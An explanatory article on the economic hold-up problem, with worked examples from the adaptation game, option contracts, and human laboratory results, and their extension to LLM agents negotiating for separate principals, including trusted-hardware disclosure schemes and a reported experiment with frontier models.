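# The hold-up problem among AI agents

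## What the hold-up problem is

The hold-up problem arises when one trading partner must put money or effort into a relationship before the two have agreed on terms. The other can then insist on better terms for itself, because the investor cannot take what it has made elsewhere. A party that foresees this invests too little, or not at all. Che and Sákovics, in *The Hold-up Problem*, define it as the case in which a trading partner can expropriate part of the return on an investment after the investor has made it. Economists developed the idea for firms that trade with one another, largely to explain why some of them merge. Researchers have since applied it to LLM agents, which are large language models that make decisions and act for a person or organisation.

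### The adaptation game

Suppose a seller owns a piece of equipment and can adapt it for one particular buyer at a cost of c = 8 (all figures are in thousands of dollars). The equipment is worth L = 10 to that buyer if it is not adapted and H = 22 if it is. It is worth nothing to anyone else in either case. The numbers come from a laboratory experiment with human subjects that Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz published in 2011. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reused them to test LLM agents.

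The seller first decides whether to adapt. The buyer sees this decision and names a price, which the seller accepts or refuses. Adapting costs 8 and adds 12 to the unit's value, so the two together gain 4.

Backward induction is a way to predict what two self-interested parties will do by solving the game from its last move to its first, with each party choosing what pays it most. At the last move, the seller compares the offered price with the zero it gets by refusing. It ignores the 8 that adapting the unit cost, because it has lost that money whether or not it sells. If the buyer offers 1 for an adapted unit, the seller ends at −7 by accepting and −8 by refusing, so it accepts. The buyer knows this, so it offers 1 for the adapted unit, worth 22, just as it would for the unadapted unit, worth 10. The seller therefore doesn't adapt the unit, since doing so would bring no extra revenue.

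| Outcome | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted, price 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Adapted, price 1 | −7 | 21 | 14 |
| Adapted, price 11 | 3 | 11 | 14 |

Play ends in the first row. Each party would be better off by 2 in the third row, so the buyer's power over the price hurts the buyer too. The buyer would gladly promise in advance to pay 11. But after the adaptation it does better by paying 1, and the seller knows this, so the seller won't believe the promise unless something binds the buyer to it. Hold-up is a commitment problem, a failure to cooperate because a party cannot make its promise or threat believable. It is also hard to spot from outside, because a seller that foresees everything doesn't adapt, and an observer never sees the buyer force the price down.

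### How large a share the investor needs

A buyer that dictates the price is an extreme case. Schmitz (2001), in *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts*, points out that no accepted theory predicts which bargaining game two parties will play. If chance decided which of them got to make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, each would receive half of the value on average. So suppose, more generally, that the seller can count on a share b of whatever the unit is worth to the buyer. It earns bH − c if it adapts and bL if it does not, and it adapts only when

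b(H − L) > c.

Here the seller adapts only if 12b > 8, or b > 2/3. Efficiency requires only that H − L > c, which holds (12 against 8) however the parties divide the value. If the seller's share is below two thirds, the seller therefore does not adapt, even though adapting is worthwhile. Under an equal split, the price is 11 for an adapted unit and 5 for an unadapted one, so the seller is left with 3 after adapting or 5 without adapting. A price of 11 looked attractive when the alternative was a price of 1, but now adapting brings in only 6 more in revenue, which does not cover its cost of 8.

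Most investments can vary in size. Let v(I) be the value that an investment of I creates, with each further dollar adding less than the one before. The efficient investment maximises v(I) − I, so v′(I) = 1, which means the last dollar invested creates exactly one dollar of value. An investor with a share b maximises b·v(I) − I instead and stops where b·v′(I) = 1, when the last dollar creates 1/b dollars of value. Since b is less than one, it invests too little. With v(I) = 8√I, for example, the efficient investment is 16 and the net gain is 16. An investor who keeps half invests only 4, and the net gain falls to 12. Any share below the whole reduces the net gain when the investment is continuous, whereas in the all-or-nothing game a share of three quarters gives the same result as the whole.

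### Four premises

The hold-up problem arises only when an investment is sunk, specific to the relationship, and impossible for a court to verify, and when the price is left to later bargaining.

If the cost were not sunk, so that the seller could undo the adaptation and recover its 8, it would refuse any price below 8. The two would then bargain over 22 − 8 = 14 instead of 22. Any positive share of 14 is more than the same share of 10, so the seller would adapt even with weak bargaining power.

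An investment is specific when it is worth much more with one partner than with any other. If a second buyer would pay 22 for the adapted unit, the first could not get it for 1. Most real investments fall between fully specific and not specific at all, and *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gave the standard way to measure where they fall. In its example, an owner installs a printing press for publisher B, who pays $5,500 a day. This just covers $4,000 of fixed cost and $1,500 of operating cost. Moved elsewhere, the press would bring in $1,000 a day after operating costs. A second publisher, C, would pay at most $3,500 a day to use it where it stands, so B can push the price down to just above $3,500 without losing the press. The $2,000 difference is the appropriable quasi-rent, the part of the return that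 the owner would lose if the relationship ended and that B can therefore try to capture by bargaining. Without publisher C, it would be $3,000. Hold-up doesn't require a monopoly in the ordinary sense. Many press owners may have competed for B's business beforehand, because the dependence begins only when the press is installed.

The same reasoning shows how specific an investment can be in the adaptation game before the seller loses money by making it. If the parties split equally whatever the unit is worth to the buyer beyond its value elsewhere, the seller's revenue is half the unit's value to the buyer plus half its value elsewhere. Adapting costs 8 and adds 6 to revenue by raising the unit's value to the buyer, so it is profitable only if it also raises the unit's value elsewhere by more than 4. Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, derives the continuous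 version, in which an investor puts a weight of one half on returns inside the relationship and one half on returns outside it. The investor is partly building value and partly, in Moore's phrase, feathering its own nest. Moore also grants that the weights depend on the bargaining rule, and that a different rule can change the theory's predictions radically.

An investment is unverifiable if the parties can see it but cannot prove it to a court or other enforcer. In the game, the buyer knows whether the seller adapted the unit. If a court could also know this, the parties would solve the problem by signing a contract that pays the seller 11 on proof of adaptation and nothing otherwise.

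That leaves the price. If the seller set it, it would ask 22 for an adapted unit and 10 for an unadapted one, and would adapt, because 22 − 8 is more than 10. Fixing the price in advance is not enough. At an agreed price of 15, the seller would collect 15 whether or not it adapted, so it would not spend the 8 on adapting. As Yao and colleagues work out, the buyer foresees paying 15 for a unit worth 10 and refuses to sign. A fixed price would work if the investment lowered the seller's own costs by 12, because the seller would keep the whole saving. But the adaptation raises the buyer's value instead, and that kind of investment is harder to protect with a contract.

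Together, the last two premises mean that the contract is incomplete, so it does not settle what each party must do in every situation that matters. The usual justification for this assumption is practical. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, assume that nobody can describe in advance, clearly enough to enforce, how production should respond to every possible state of the world. Schmitz reports that some theorists object that models of incomplete contracts often compare a few simple contracts, all of them inefficient, without showing that a better-designed one would not solve the problem. Much of that argument depends on whether the parties can rule out renegotiation, the replacement of agreed terms with new ones after the investment is made.

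### Where the idea comes from

Ronald Coase wrote in a letter of March 1932 that a firm with costly equipment serving a single customer risks the customer going elsewhere or forcing down the price. The businessmen he raised this with said contracts could deal with the risk, for instance by having the customer buy the equipment. The term "hold-up" came into its modern use much later. *The holdup game* (2020) credits this use to Victor Goldberg, who wrote in 1976 that once a firm has built its plant near a supplier, the supplier is partly shielded from competition and can "hold up" the firm.

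Klein and colleagues turned the observation into a theory of mergers two years later. They argued that as quasi-rents grow, the cost of protecting them by contract rises faster than the cost of owning both sides, so the two sides tend to end up under one owner. They also saw that the hold-up problem does more than prevent investments. A publisher that fears being held up by its printer may keep standby presses it would not otherwise want, or hold larger stocks. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, built a general account of economic organisation on similar ideas. He used the term "fundamental transformation" for the change from many possible partners before an investment to one actual partner after it, and argued that private arrangements between partners, rather than courts, do much to keep them in line.

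Neither account explained why a supplier that exploits its customer as an independent firm would behave any better as the customer's employee. Grossman and Hart answered that a merger changes who owns the assets, and that ownership is the right to decide everything about an asset that the contract leaves open. If a publisher unexpectedly wants a second print run and the contract does not provide for one, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it. That right improves the owner's bargaining position and therefore its incentive to invest, but it weakens the other party's position and incentive, so integration has a drawback as well as a benefit.

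In 1988, Oliver Hart and John Moore then modelled the later bargaining as several rounds of offers with a last date for trade. According to Schmitz, they found that a contract can still lead to efficient investment when only one side invests and does so to lower its own costs, but not when both sides invest. The second result depends on their assumption that courts cannot order a specified amount of trade.

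The example most textbooks use is disputed. In 1919 Fisher Body agreed to supply General Motors with closed car bodies for ten years at cost plus 17.6 per cent, and General Motors agreed to buy almost all of its closed bodies from Fisher. Klein and colleagues held that when demand soared, Fisher exploited these terms and refused to build plants beside General Motors' own, until General Motors bought the company out in 1926. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, concluded from the records that no hold-up had taken place. He points out that General Motors had owned 60 per cent of Fisher since 1919, and that the body plants Fisher built between 1922 and 1925 were near General Motors' plants. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, accepts that the new plants of 1922–24 were in the right places, but replies that Fisher made General Motors pay half of the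 additional capital for them while the price formula stayed the same. Coase considers it normal for customers to pay for equipment dedicated to them, so the remaining disagreement is over whether that payment was a hold-up.

### Hold-up and other failures of cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, even if it is certain the other will cooperate, but both are worse off when both defect than when both cooperate. In the adaptation game, only the buyer would gain by breaking a promise. The seller would adapt if it could be certain of receiving 11 for an adapted unit and 1 for an unadapted one.

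The trust game is more similar to the hold-up problem. One player hands over money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player, the trustee, decides how much to give back. A trustee who returns nothing resembles a buyer who offers 1 for a unit worth 22. But the trustee already has the money, whereas the buyer gets the unit only if the seller agrees to the sale. If the seller refuses, the buyer forgoes a gain of 21. Bargaining power and other customers matter in hold-up because the seller has this veto, while the first player in a trust game has neither. If the seller will accept any positive price, the veto has almost no value and the two games are nearly the same.

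Hold-up differs from moral hazard, or hidden effort, in which an employer cannot see how hard an employee works and so may pay for effort it doesn't get. In hold-up, the buyer sees the adaptation and exploits it. Better monitoring by the buyer would therefore make no difference unless it produced evidence that a court would accept.

Breach is the failure to do what an agreement requires. A buyer that agreed to pay 11 on proof of adaptation, but pays 1 after receiving the proof, is in breach, and the remedy is enforcement, whereas offering 1 without any prior agreement is not a breach. The early literature did not separate breach from hold-up. Klein and colleagues defined opportunistic behaviour as unanticipated non-fulfilment of a contract, and Williamson spoke of "self-interest seeking with guile". Klein later rejected the suggestion of deceit, arguing that a gap in the contract is enough,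 provided that the party who profits from it does not have too much reputation to lose. A party can still use a threat of breach to carry out a hold-up. If a press owner threatens to remove the press in the middle of a contract, the threatened act is illegal, but the newspaper cannot wait for a lawsuit and may agree to a higher price.

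## How hold-up can arise between AI agents

The players in the adaptation game can be AI agents. Hold-up can arise between two of them if they act for different principals (the people or organisations they serve), one has to invest before they agree on terms, the investment is specific to the relationship, and the other agent cannot commit to sharing the gain. How well these conditions hold depends on the type of investment, which may be building software for one partner, revealing valuable information, or coming to rely on access that someone else controls.

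### Building for one partner

Suppose a supplier's LLM agent can write and test software that connects the supplier's stock records to one retailer's ordering system, and the work has the same cost and value as in the adaptation game. If the retailer's agent can name the fee after the connection works, it will offer 1, so the supplier's agent won't build the software.

If one company owned both agents and wanted the largest combined payoff, its agents would build the connection, because the fee would only move money between the company's own accounts. Human managers keep interests of their own after a merger, but software agents need not, so common ownership may work better for agents than for people unless the owner tells each agent to maximise its own budget.

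Hold-up is less likely when software is cheap to build. If a connection costs 8, the supplier needs more than two thirds of the value to make building it worthwhile. If an agent can build it for 0.8, just over one fifteenth is enough. But where the retailer dictates the fee, building brings in no extra revenue, so even a small cost deters the investment. Shared technical standards also reduce the risk, because the supplier can reuse most of the software with other retailers. Some work is still specific to one retailer, such as learning its exceptions or passing its security review.

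The retailer's agent could promise at the start to pay 11. But the promise is worth little if the retailer can rewrite the agent's instructions once the software is running, so the supplier has to trust both the agent and whoever controls it.

### Revealing information before payment

A buyer will not pay for information before inspecting it, but after inspecting it, the buyer no longer needs to pay. Economists call this Kenneth Arrow's information paradox. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes it as closely related to hold-up.

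*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models the problem with an inventor whose idea is worth ω with an investor's help and α₀ω without it, where α₀ is at most one. The inventor chooses how much of the idea to reveal, and the investor can then use that part without paying. The inventor therefore reveals nothing. If ω = 0.8 and α₀ = 0.5, the inventor earns 0.4 alone, and the two lose the other 0.4 they could have created together.

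This case fits the conditions less well than the first. Revealing the idea is irreversible, but the idea is not specific to this investor, since the inventor could have taken it to any other. After revealing it, the inventor has nothing left to withhold, which makes the case closer to the trust game. It becomes hold-up in the strict sense if the investor still needs the inventor's help to make the idea work.

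AI agents offer a remedy that human negotiators can't, because people cannot forget on demand. In the scheme of Stephenson and colleagues, both sides send agents into a trusted execution environment, which is secure hardware running a program that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The inventor's agent reveals everything there. If the agents agree, the program releases the idea and the payment together; otherwise it deletes the whole exchange. The two sides split equally whatever the idea is worth beyond the inventor's fallback, so the inventor receives (1 + α₀)/2 of the idea's value. In the example, the price is 0.6 and the investor keeps 0.2, so both do better than before.

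The hardware protects an idea only up to a certain value. Suppose an attack needs k hardware providers to collude, each has an independent chance p of detection, one detection exposes them all, and each then pays a penalty C. The idea is safe as long as

ω ≤ kC · (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

With three providers and a 50% chance of detecting each, the limit is 21 times the penalty. An inventor whose idea is worth more than that reveals only part of it.

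The inventor's agent must also recognise when it is safe to disclose the invention. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) ran 2,000 trials in which ten models played the inventor's agent and answered a buyer's question about an invention. Another model scored how much each answer disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.30 when the prompt described an ordinary environment and 0.45 when it described a secure one. The average was 0.47 when a simulated hardware check confirmed that the environment was secure and 0.09 when the check failed. In theory, the agents should disclose nothing in the ordinary environment and everything in the one confirmed to be secure.

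All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, but their responses to a passed check differed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. The score measures disclosure, not belief, so some models may have disclosed less for reasons unrelated to security. Even so, a device that makes investment safe achieves little if the investor's agent responds by disclosing less.

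### Depending on a platform's permission

In the third case, a user lets an AI agent shop, book or write messages through the user's own account on a platform. The user spends time setting up tasks and preferences, and the agent's provider adapts it to the platform. The platform can then block automated access or demand a share of the gains for allowing it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models this case on the disputes between Amazon and Perplexity over AI-assisted shopping and between WeChat and Doubao over agents in a messaging service.

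The user, the provider and the platform are separate principals, and much of what the user and provider have built is useless on another platform. A lasting promise of access is hard to write because interfaces, agents' abilities and security threats all change. The platform also has good reasons to keep some control, since an agent that reads a user's messages handles other people's private information.

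In Zhang and Xu's model, the user, the provider and the platform all invest and then divide the value according to the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the three could join. The access rule changes only what the user and the provider could achieve together without the platform's cooperation.

Under platform control, this outside value is zero. Under user control, the platform may not refuse an agent that the user has authorised, so the outside value is positive. The user's and the provider's payoffs each include one sixth of this value, so both have more reason to invest. But the provider does not bear all the harm from fraud or privacy leaks, so it does too little to prevent them. Under certified delegation, an agent that meets a published risk standard has protected access, and the platform can refuse any other agent.

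Zhang and Xu illustrate the comparison with parameters they chose rather than estimated. Total welfare is 19.5 per cent below the best possible under platform control, 17.5 per cent below under user control and 9.5 per cent below under certified delegation. Removing the platform's veto recovers only two percentage points because the user and provider can create only about a quarter of the full value without the platform, and each receives only a sixth of that quarter.

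Certification does better mainly because it requires more investment. The provider invests 1.08 under user control but must invest 1.96 to qualify for certification. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that the provider might not do so without a subsidy or some other inducement, and the parameters they list include no cost of running the scheme. Certification also relaxes one of the premises on which hold-up depends, because a third party verifies part of the investment.

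### The missing promise

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) distinguishes two reasons why cooperation fails. In an information problem, the parties know too little about each other or the situation. In a commitment problem, they may fail to cooperate even if they know everything relevant. The paper's example of a commitment problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where better communication alone does not help, but a player that could bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does would solve it.

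They do not mention hold-up when they discuss commitment, but it seems to belong there, since neither party in the adaptation game lacks relevant information. The disclosure case has both an information problem and a commitment problem, because the investor lacks information and the obvious solution, revealing it, leaves the inventor dependent on a promise.

A commitment device is anything that removes a party's later options or leaves it worse off if it breaks its word. Dafoe and colleagues call a device unilateral if one party can set it up alone and multilateral if others must consent, as with a legal contract. A commitment is unconditional if it fixes an action whatever happens, and conditional if the action depends on events or on what others do.

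In the adaptation game, an unconditional promise to pay 11 fails just as a price fixed in advance does. Suppose instead that the buyer binds itself to pay p if the seller adapts the unit, and remains free to bargain if not. The seller then earns p − 8 by adapting, and the buyer keeps 22 − p. If the buyer could otherwise get the unadapted unit for almost nothing, the seller would earn about 0 and the buyer about 10 without the promise. Both gain from it when

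8 < p < 12.

If an unadapted unit is priced at 1, as in the earlier examples, the range becomes 9 < p < 13. Both ranges are 4 wide, which is the value that adaptation adds. At any price inside the range, the buyer loses because it cannot make the promise.

Dafoe and colleagues list several devices that could make such a promise credible: reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, contracts, and secure hardware or software that carries out an agreement automatically. Reputation works only if the parties expect enough future trade. A buyer that promises 11 and pays 1 gains 10 immediately. If the seller never adapts for it again, the buyer earns 9 instead of 11 on each later deal, so it keeps its word only if it expects at least five more deals.

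A trusted third party could inspect the unit and set the price, while enforcing a contract requires proof that a court will accept. Automatic payment also requires proof, but software can sometimes provide it. For example, the retailer could deposit the fee with a program that releases it when the connection passes agreed tests. Any part of the work that no test covers would still be open to hold-up.

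### Whether agents commit better or worse than people

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect people and other agents to place little trust in AI agents by default, because agents can deceive and their owners can run them remotely and easily create or destroy them. Hammond and colleagues also suggest that agents could serve as commitment devices by carrying out actions under complicated conditions, which would help with incomplete contracts. They cite Schmitz's 2001 survey of the hold-up problem on both points but don't work out how hold-up between agents would happen.

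Identity matters in the calculation with five future deals because a buyer's agent that can return under a new name loses nothing by paying 1. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that AI agents are not legal entities and that anonymity lets one person operate many false identities. They propose linking agents to a legally responsible person or company, much as number plates link cars to their owners. A linked agent can draw on its owner's reputation, and a partner can sue the owner. The disadvantage therefore comes mostly from missing identification, which institutions can supply.

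The long-standing argument that agents could commit better than people assumes that they can read each other's code to see whether a promise will be kept. Hammond and colleagues note that this idea has yet to find practical applications. Leskelä suggests in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that AI systems built by today's methods may be as opaque to one another as human brains, which would make such inspection difficult. People share an evolutionary history that adapted them to judge one another, but separately trained systems may lack anything similar. Leskelä considers a much more powerful arbitrator that would assess agents' intentions, but the cost of running it might exceed the gains from the agreements it makes possible.

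Automatic enforcement avoids this difficulty, because a program that holds the fee and pays it when the tests pass makes the promise credible even if nobody understands the agent that made it. The better argument that AI agents can reduce hold-up is therefore that their work and payments are often digital, so a machine can check the work and release the payment. This argument is strongest for narrow, testable tasks and weak for tasks that require judgement.

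### When transparency hurts the investor

Making agents readable could also expose what an investor would prefer to hide. In *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem*, Gul (2001) studied a buyer that secretly invests to raise its valuation of a good, while the seller makes all the offers. If the seller makes offers in quick succession, the buyer invests efficiently, even though the seller still takes all the surplus.

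*The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments* (Krähmer, 2024) explains why hiding the investment does not by itself solve the hold-up problem when the seller makes only one offer. In a version with the numbers used here, the buyer can pay 8 to raise its valuation from 10 to 22. If the seller always asked 10, the buyer would always invest, but then the seller would prefer to ask 22, and a buyer who expected that price would never invest. In equilibrium both randomise: the buyer invests with probability 5/11, and the seller asks 22 with probability 1/3 and 10 otherwise. The investments add about 1.8 on average, but the parties lose exactly as much when the seller asks 22 and a buyer who has not invested refuses. With rapid repeated offers, the seller can soon lower a refused price, so little value is lost. The paper shows that the buyer also does better, even with a single offer,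 if each increase in the chance of a high valuation costs more than the last.

Neither paper concerns AI agents, so the claim that an agent would lose this protection if the other side could read its records is an inference. Gul's result also does not transfer directly to the adaptation game, because the seller there invests in something the buyer values, and the buyer would not pay for an adaptation it could not see. The seller can instead benefit from hiding its alternatives. Goldlücke (2011), in *Investments as Signals of Outside Options*, analyses a seller that adapts a good for one buyer and privately knows how much of the value it could obtain on its own. The seller has an extra reason to invest, because investing suggests that it has good alternatives. But if the buyer wrongly suspects a bluff, it makes a low offer and the sale falls through.

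An agent may therefore do best to make its payment rule readable while keeping its principal's costs and alternatives private. This is unsettled in theory, since Krähmer cites work in which better information for the other side can raise or lower investment.

### Commitment used against the partner

A device that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective if the attacker can guarantee to restore the victim's data after payment. They also warn that such devices can be rigid, citing the Soviet Perimeter system, which was built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership were incapacitated and left little chance to override it once triggered.

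The same power supports low take-it-or-leave-it offers in bargaining. Suppose that ordinary bargaining would give the seller in the adaptation game three quarters of the unit's value. The seller would adapt and earn 8.5, leaving the buyer 5.5. If the buyer can first lock its agent so that it never pays more than 1, the seller does not adapt, and the buyer ends with 9. The lock reduces the total value by 4 but gives the buyer 3.5 more. A buyer that can make conditional promises would do even better by offering just over 9 for an adapted unit and 1 for an unadapted one. The seller would then adapt, but the buyer would keep nearly 13 of the total of 14.

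Stephenson and colleagues notice that the spending limit an investor gives its agent to guard against overpayment can similarly commit the investor to a low price if the limit is low. This may backfire, because inventors with better alternatives walk away and others can respond by revealing less. A buyer can also commit to a low price by forgetting. Schlegel and Sun describe a buyer in a bazaar who repeatedly erases their own memory of the haggling and never raises an offer of $4,000 for a rug priced at $10,000. The vendor sees that waiting is pointless and gives in.

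Hammond and colleagues suggest that researchers design agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. That would reduce the danger of rigid commitments. But if a buyer can renegotiate its promise to pay 11 after the seller has adapted the unit, the seller again has no reason to adapt it.

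## Which contracts protect an investment

Courts cannot check whether the seller adapted the unit, so they cannot enforce a contract that pays for adaptation. But the parties can sign a contract that makes the buyer want the unit only if the seller has adapted it. The simplest is an option contract, which lets the buyer purchase at a fixed price after seeing what the seller did. Whether it protects the investment depends on the price and on whether the parties can renegotiate.

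### Four versions of the game

As before, the seller can spend c = 8 to raise the unit's value to the buyer from L = 10 to H = 22. Suppose both parties first decide whether to take part (or, if there is a contract, whether to sign it), and both earn 0 if either declines. To keep the arithmetic simple, also suppose the seller will accept a price of 0 rather than 1, which changes none of the decisions.

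For the reasons given earlier, the seller doesn't adapt without a contract, and the buyer refuses to sign one at a fixed price of K = 15.

Another contract gives the buyer an option to buy at 15 and rules out any other sale. The buyer takes an adapted unit, which leaves it 22 − 15 = 7, and declines an unadapted one, on which it would lose 5. The seller therefore receives 15 only if it adapts, so it adapts and earns 7.

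In the last version, the option is renegotiable, so the buyer can let it lapse and then offer a new price. If the seller has adapted the unit, the buyer still gets 7 by exercising the option, but it gets 22 by letting the option lapse and offering 0. The seller accepts because it has no other customer. The seller foresees this, so it doesn't adapt the unit.

| Contract | Seller's revenue if it adapts | Seller's revenue if it does not | Outcome | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
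|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Not adapted | 0 | 10 |
| Fixed price of 15 | 15 | 15 | Buyer refuses to sign | 0 | 0 |
| Option at 15 | 15 | 0 | Adapted | 7 | 7 |
| Renegotiable option at 15 | 0 | 0 | Not adapted | 0 | 10 |

### Setting the option price

Even without renegotiation, the option works only at certain prices. If K is below L, the buyer purchases the unit whether or not the seller adapts it, so adapting only adds cost. If K is above H, the buyer never purchases. Between L and H, the buyer purchases only an adapted unit, and the seller earns K − c by adapting and 0 otherwise, so K must also exceed c. The condition is therefore

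max(L, c) < K < H,

which here means a price between 10 and 22.

A price in this range does not necessarily make both parties better off. At 15 the buyer earns 7, whereas without a contract it would get an unadapted unit for nothing and earn 10. A buyer that could choose between the two would turn the option down. It gains only if 22 − K > 10, so both parties prefer the option to no contract only when

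10 < K < 12.

At a price of 11, for example, the seller earns 3 and the buyer earns 11. The parties could also keep the price at 15 and have the seller pay the buyer between 3 and 7 for signing.

Preventing renegotiation is harder than setting a price. Once the buyer has declined an adapted unit, a sale at any price between 0 and 22 is better for both parties than no sale. Both would then want to drop the ban on new offers, and nobody else has a reason to enforce it.

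### Whose value the investment raises

Some contracts still protect an investment when the parties can renegotiate, but mostly when the investment benefits the investor. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, used Hart and Moore's 1988 model and assumed that a court can verify whether the seller delivered. Their contract gives the seller the option to deliver, with one payment for delivering and another for not delivering. This is enough to make both investment and trade efficient.

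Suppose spending 8 would cut the seller's own production cost from 14 to 2, and the contract pays 15 on delivery and nothing otherwise. If the buyer offers less after the investment, the seller can ignore the offer, deliver and collect 15. It keeps the whole saving of 12, so it invests. In the adaptation game, the same right gives the seller no reason to invest, because it would deliver an unadapted unit and still collect 15.

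Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, showed that an ordinary fixed-price contract for a set quantity can also work. In their model the seller's investment lowers its production cost, and the parties renegotiate the quantity once they know how much trade is worthwhile. Suppose the investment saves 1 on every unit, that the efficient quantity will turn out to be 4 or 8 with equal probability, and that the parties split any gain from renegotiating equally. If they contract for 6 units, the seller is sure of a saving of 6 and bears or receives half of any change:

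- If 8 units are efficient, the seller gains 6 + ½(8 − 6) = 7 from an investment that saves 8. Edlin and Reichelstein call the shortfall a holdup tax.
- If 4 units are efficient, it gains 6 + ½(4 − 6) = 5 from an investment that saves 4. They call the excess a breach subsidy.

The seller gains 6 on average, exactly what the investment saves, so it invests efficiently. Without a contract it would gain only 3. If the remedy is specific performance (an order to carry out the contract), the court needs to observe only delivery and payment.

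The adaptation game has the opposite kind of investment, which economists call cooperative because it directly benefits the other party. Che and Hausch (1999) showed in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* that, for these investments, parties who cannot commit not to renegotiate can do no better than to sign nothing and bargain afterwards. Their 1997 working paper showed that efficient schemes exist if the parties can make that commitment. The two options at 15 illustrate both findings.

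How bad this result is depends on how renegotiation works. In the renegotiable option above, the buyer cannot return to the option after letting it lapse. Suppose instead that the option stays open until the seller has answered the new offer. If the buyer offers 0 for an adapted unit, the seller can refuse, because the buyer will then exercise the option and earn 7 instead of nothing. The seller can count on 15, so it adapts. *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored* examines cases like this, in which a buyer proposes something inefficient to improve its bargaining position, and argues for a way of modelling them under which a buyer's option is enough for efficient investment. It therefore matters a good deal to a contract designer when the option expires and whether the buyer can give it up early.

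Damages for breach can also protect an investment. *Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments* compares several rules and finds that expectation damages, which give the victim of a breach the profit it would have made, induce no cooperative investment. Reliance damages, which reimburse what the victim spent, lead to the efficient outcome if the parties can renegotiate. In the adaptation game, reliance damages would require a buyer that refused an adapted unit to pay the seller 8. The seller could then adapt without risk, and any share of the extra value would make adapting worthwhile. But a court would have to establish that the seller spent the 8, which is assumed to be impossible in the game.

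### What people did

*Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reports a laboratory test of these predictions with 960 participants. Each pair played once, for euros, with the same costs and values and a contract price of 15. Sellers invested in 41.5 per cent of pairs without a contract (22 of 53), although theory predicts that none would. They invested in 23.4 per cent of pairs with a fixed price (15 of 64) and 90.9 per cent with the option (50 of 55). They invested in 67.2 per cent with the renegotiable option (43 of 64), which in theory is worth no more than having no contract.

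The investment without a contract fits the pattern in *Experiments on the hold-up problem and delegation* (Yang, 2021), which reviewed 26 experiments and found that people invest too little, but more than they would if everyone cared only about money. In one of these experiments, almost half of the participants who set the terms offered a division that left both sides with the same profit after subtracting the investor's cost. In the adaptation game, a price of 15 gives this equal division.

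Fairness of this kind doesn't obviously explain why the renegotiable option raised investment further. As Yao and colleagues summarise the argument, a buyer who cares about the seller's payoff should pay the same price with or without the option, because it can choose the price either way. Hoppe and Schmitz drew on Hart and Moore's 2008 idea that a contract is a reference point that shapes what each party feels entitled to. A seller who has signed a contract naming a price of 15 may feel cheated by an offer of 1 and reject it. Rejecting costs the seller only 1 but the buyer 21, so a buyer who expects this reaction will exercise the option or offer close to 15.

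The best evidence for this account comes from a different experiment, reported in *Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012). Buyers and sellers agreed on a price for delivery on a particular day. If another day turned out to be better, the seller could demand a markup for changing the day. A second group bargained with the same starting price and the same payoffs if they failed to agree, but had never signed a contract. Sellers who had signed a contract asked for markups 45 per cent lower than sellers who had not. Since both groups saw a starting price, naming a price does not by itself explain the difference.

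It is less clear that reference points explain Hoppe and Schmitz's result. Bartling and Schmidt's participants made no investment and negotiated their own contracts, whereas Hoppe and Schmitz fixed the terms for theirs. This difference may matter. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) found that flexible contracts led people to perform worse out of grievance, and they suggest that competition beforehand makes the terms seem legitimate. Bartling and Schmidt report that in an earlier study by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, the difference between flexible and rigid contracts disappeared when the experimenters imposed the contract. But Bartling and Schmidt found no sign in their own experiment that competition strengthens the effect. Hoppe and Schmitz also had no treatment that named a price of 15 without a contract, so the price itself may have helped by suggesting an equal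 division. In a 2009 version of their paper, with 490 participants, they wrote that reference points can explain the finding, but in the published version they wrote only that the finding "might be attributed to" reference points.

### What LLM agents did

Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2026 with two LLM agents, Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI. They told each agent whom it represented, gave it the full rules and payoffs, and instructed it to maximise its principal's profit. Each agent saw the other's moves but not its reasons, and the two could not exchange messages. The researchers wrote 96 business scenarios, such as a seawater treatment unit adapted to one aquarium's tanks, and tripled all the amounts in half of them. They also added a fifth treatment with no contract, in which 15 was mentioned as a commonly quoted but non-binding price.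 With three pairings of seller and buyer, this made 1,440 games.

Sellers adapted in all 288 games with the strict option and in none of the 864 games with no contract, a reference price or a renegotiable option. Every buyer refused to sign in the 288 fixed-price games. One Opus seller facing the renegotiable option explained, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt." Among people, the same option had raised investment by about 26 percentage points.

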